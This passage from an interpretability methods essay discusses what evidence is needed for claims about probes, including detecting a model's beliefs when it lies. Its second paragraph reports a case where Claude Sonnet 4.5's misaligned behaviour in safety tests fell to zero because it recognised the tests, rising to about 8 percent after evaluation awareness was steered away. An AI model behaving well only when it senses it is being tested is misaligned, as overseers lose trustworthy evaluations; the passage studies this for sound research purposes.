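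To show that a probe saves money, a paper needs to compare its error rates and costs on realistic data with those of a well-tuned alternative. To show that the probe warns earlier, it needs a baseline that uses the text and output available at the time of the warning. Neither claim requires the probe to be independent of the output. A claim that the probe adds information beyond the output needs a test of incremental value, and a claim that it shows what a model believes when the model is lying needs cases where the belief and the answer differ.

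A result can support a practical claim without settling the claim about understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent, which was enough to show that the zero couldn't be trusted. To treat 8 percent as the rate outside tests, they would also need evidence that the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested without making it less careful in general.

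The answer-labelled belief score could also have a practical use. If the model reasons at length before it answers, a score computed at the end of the prompt might predict the answer without the model having to generate the reasoning. The researcher would then have to show that the score predicts answers better than the text and the first-token probabilities do, and should call it an answer forecast.
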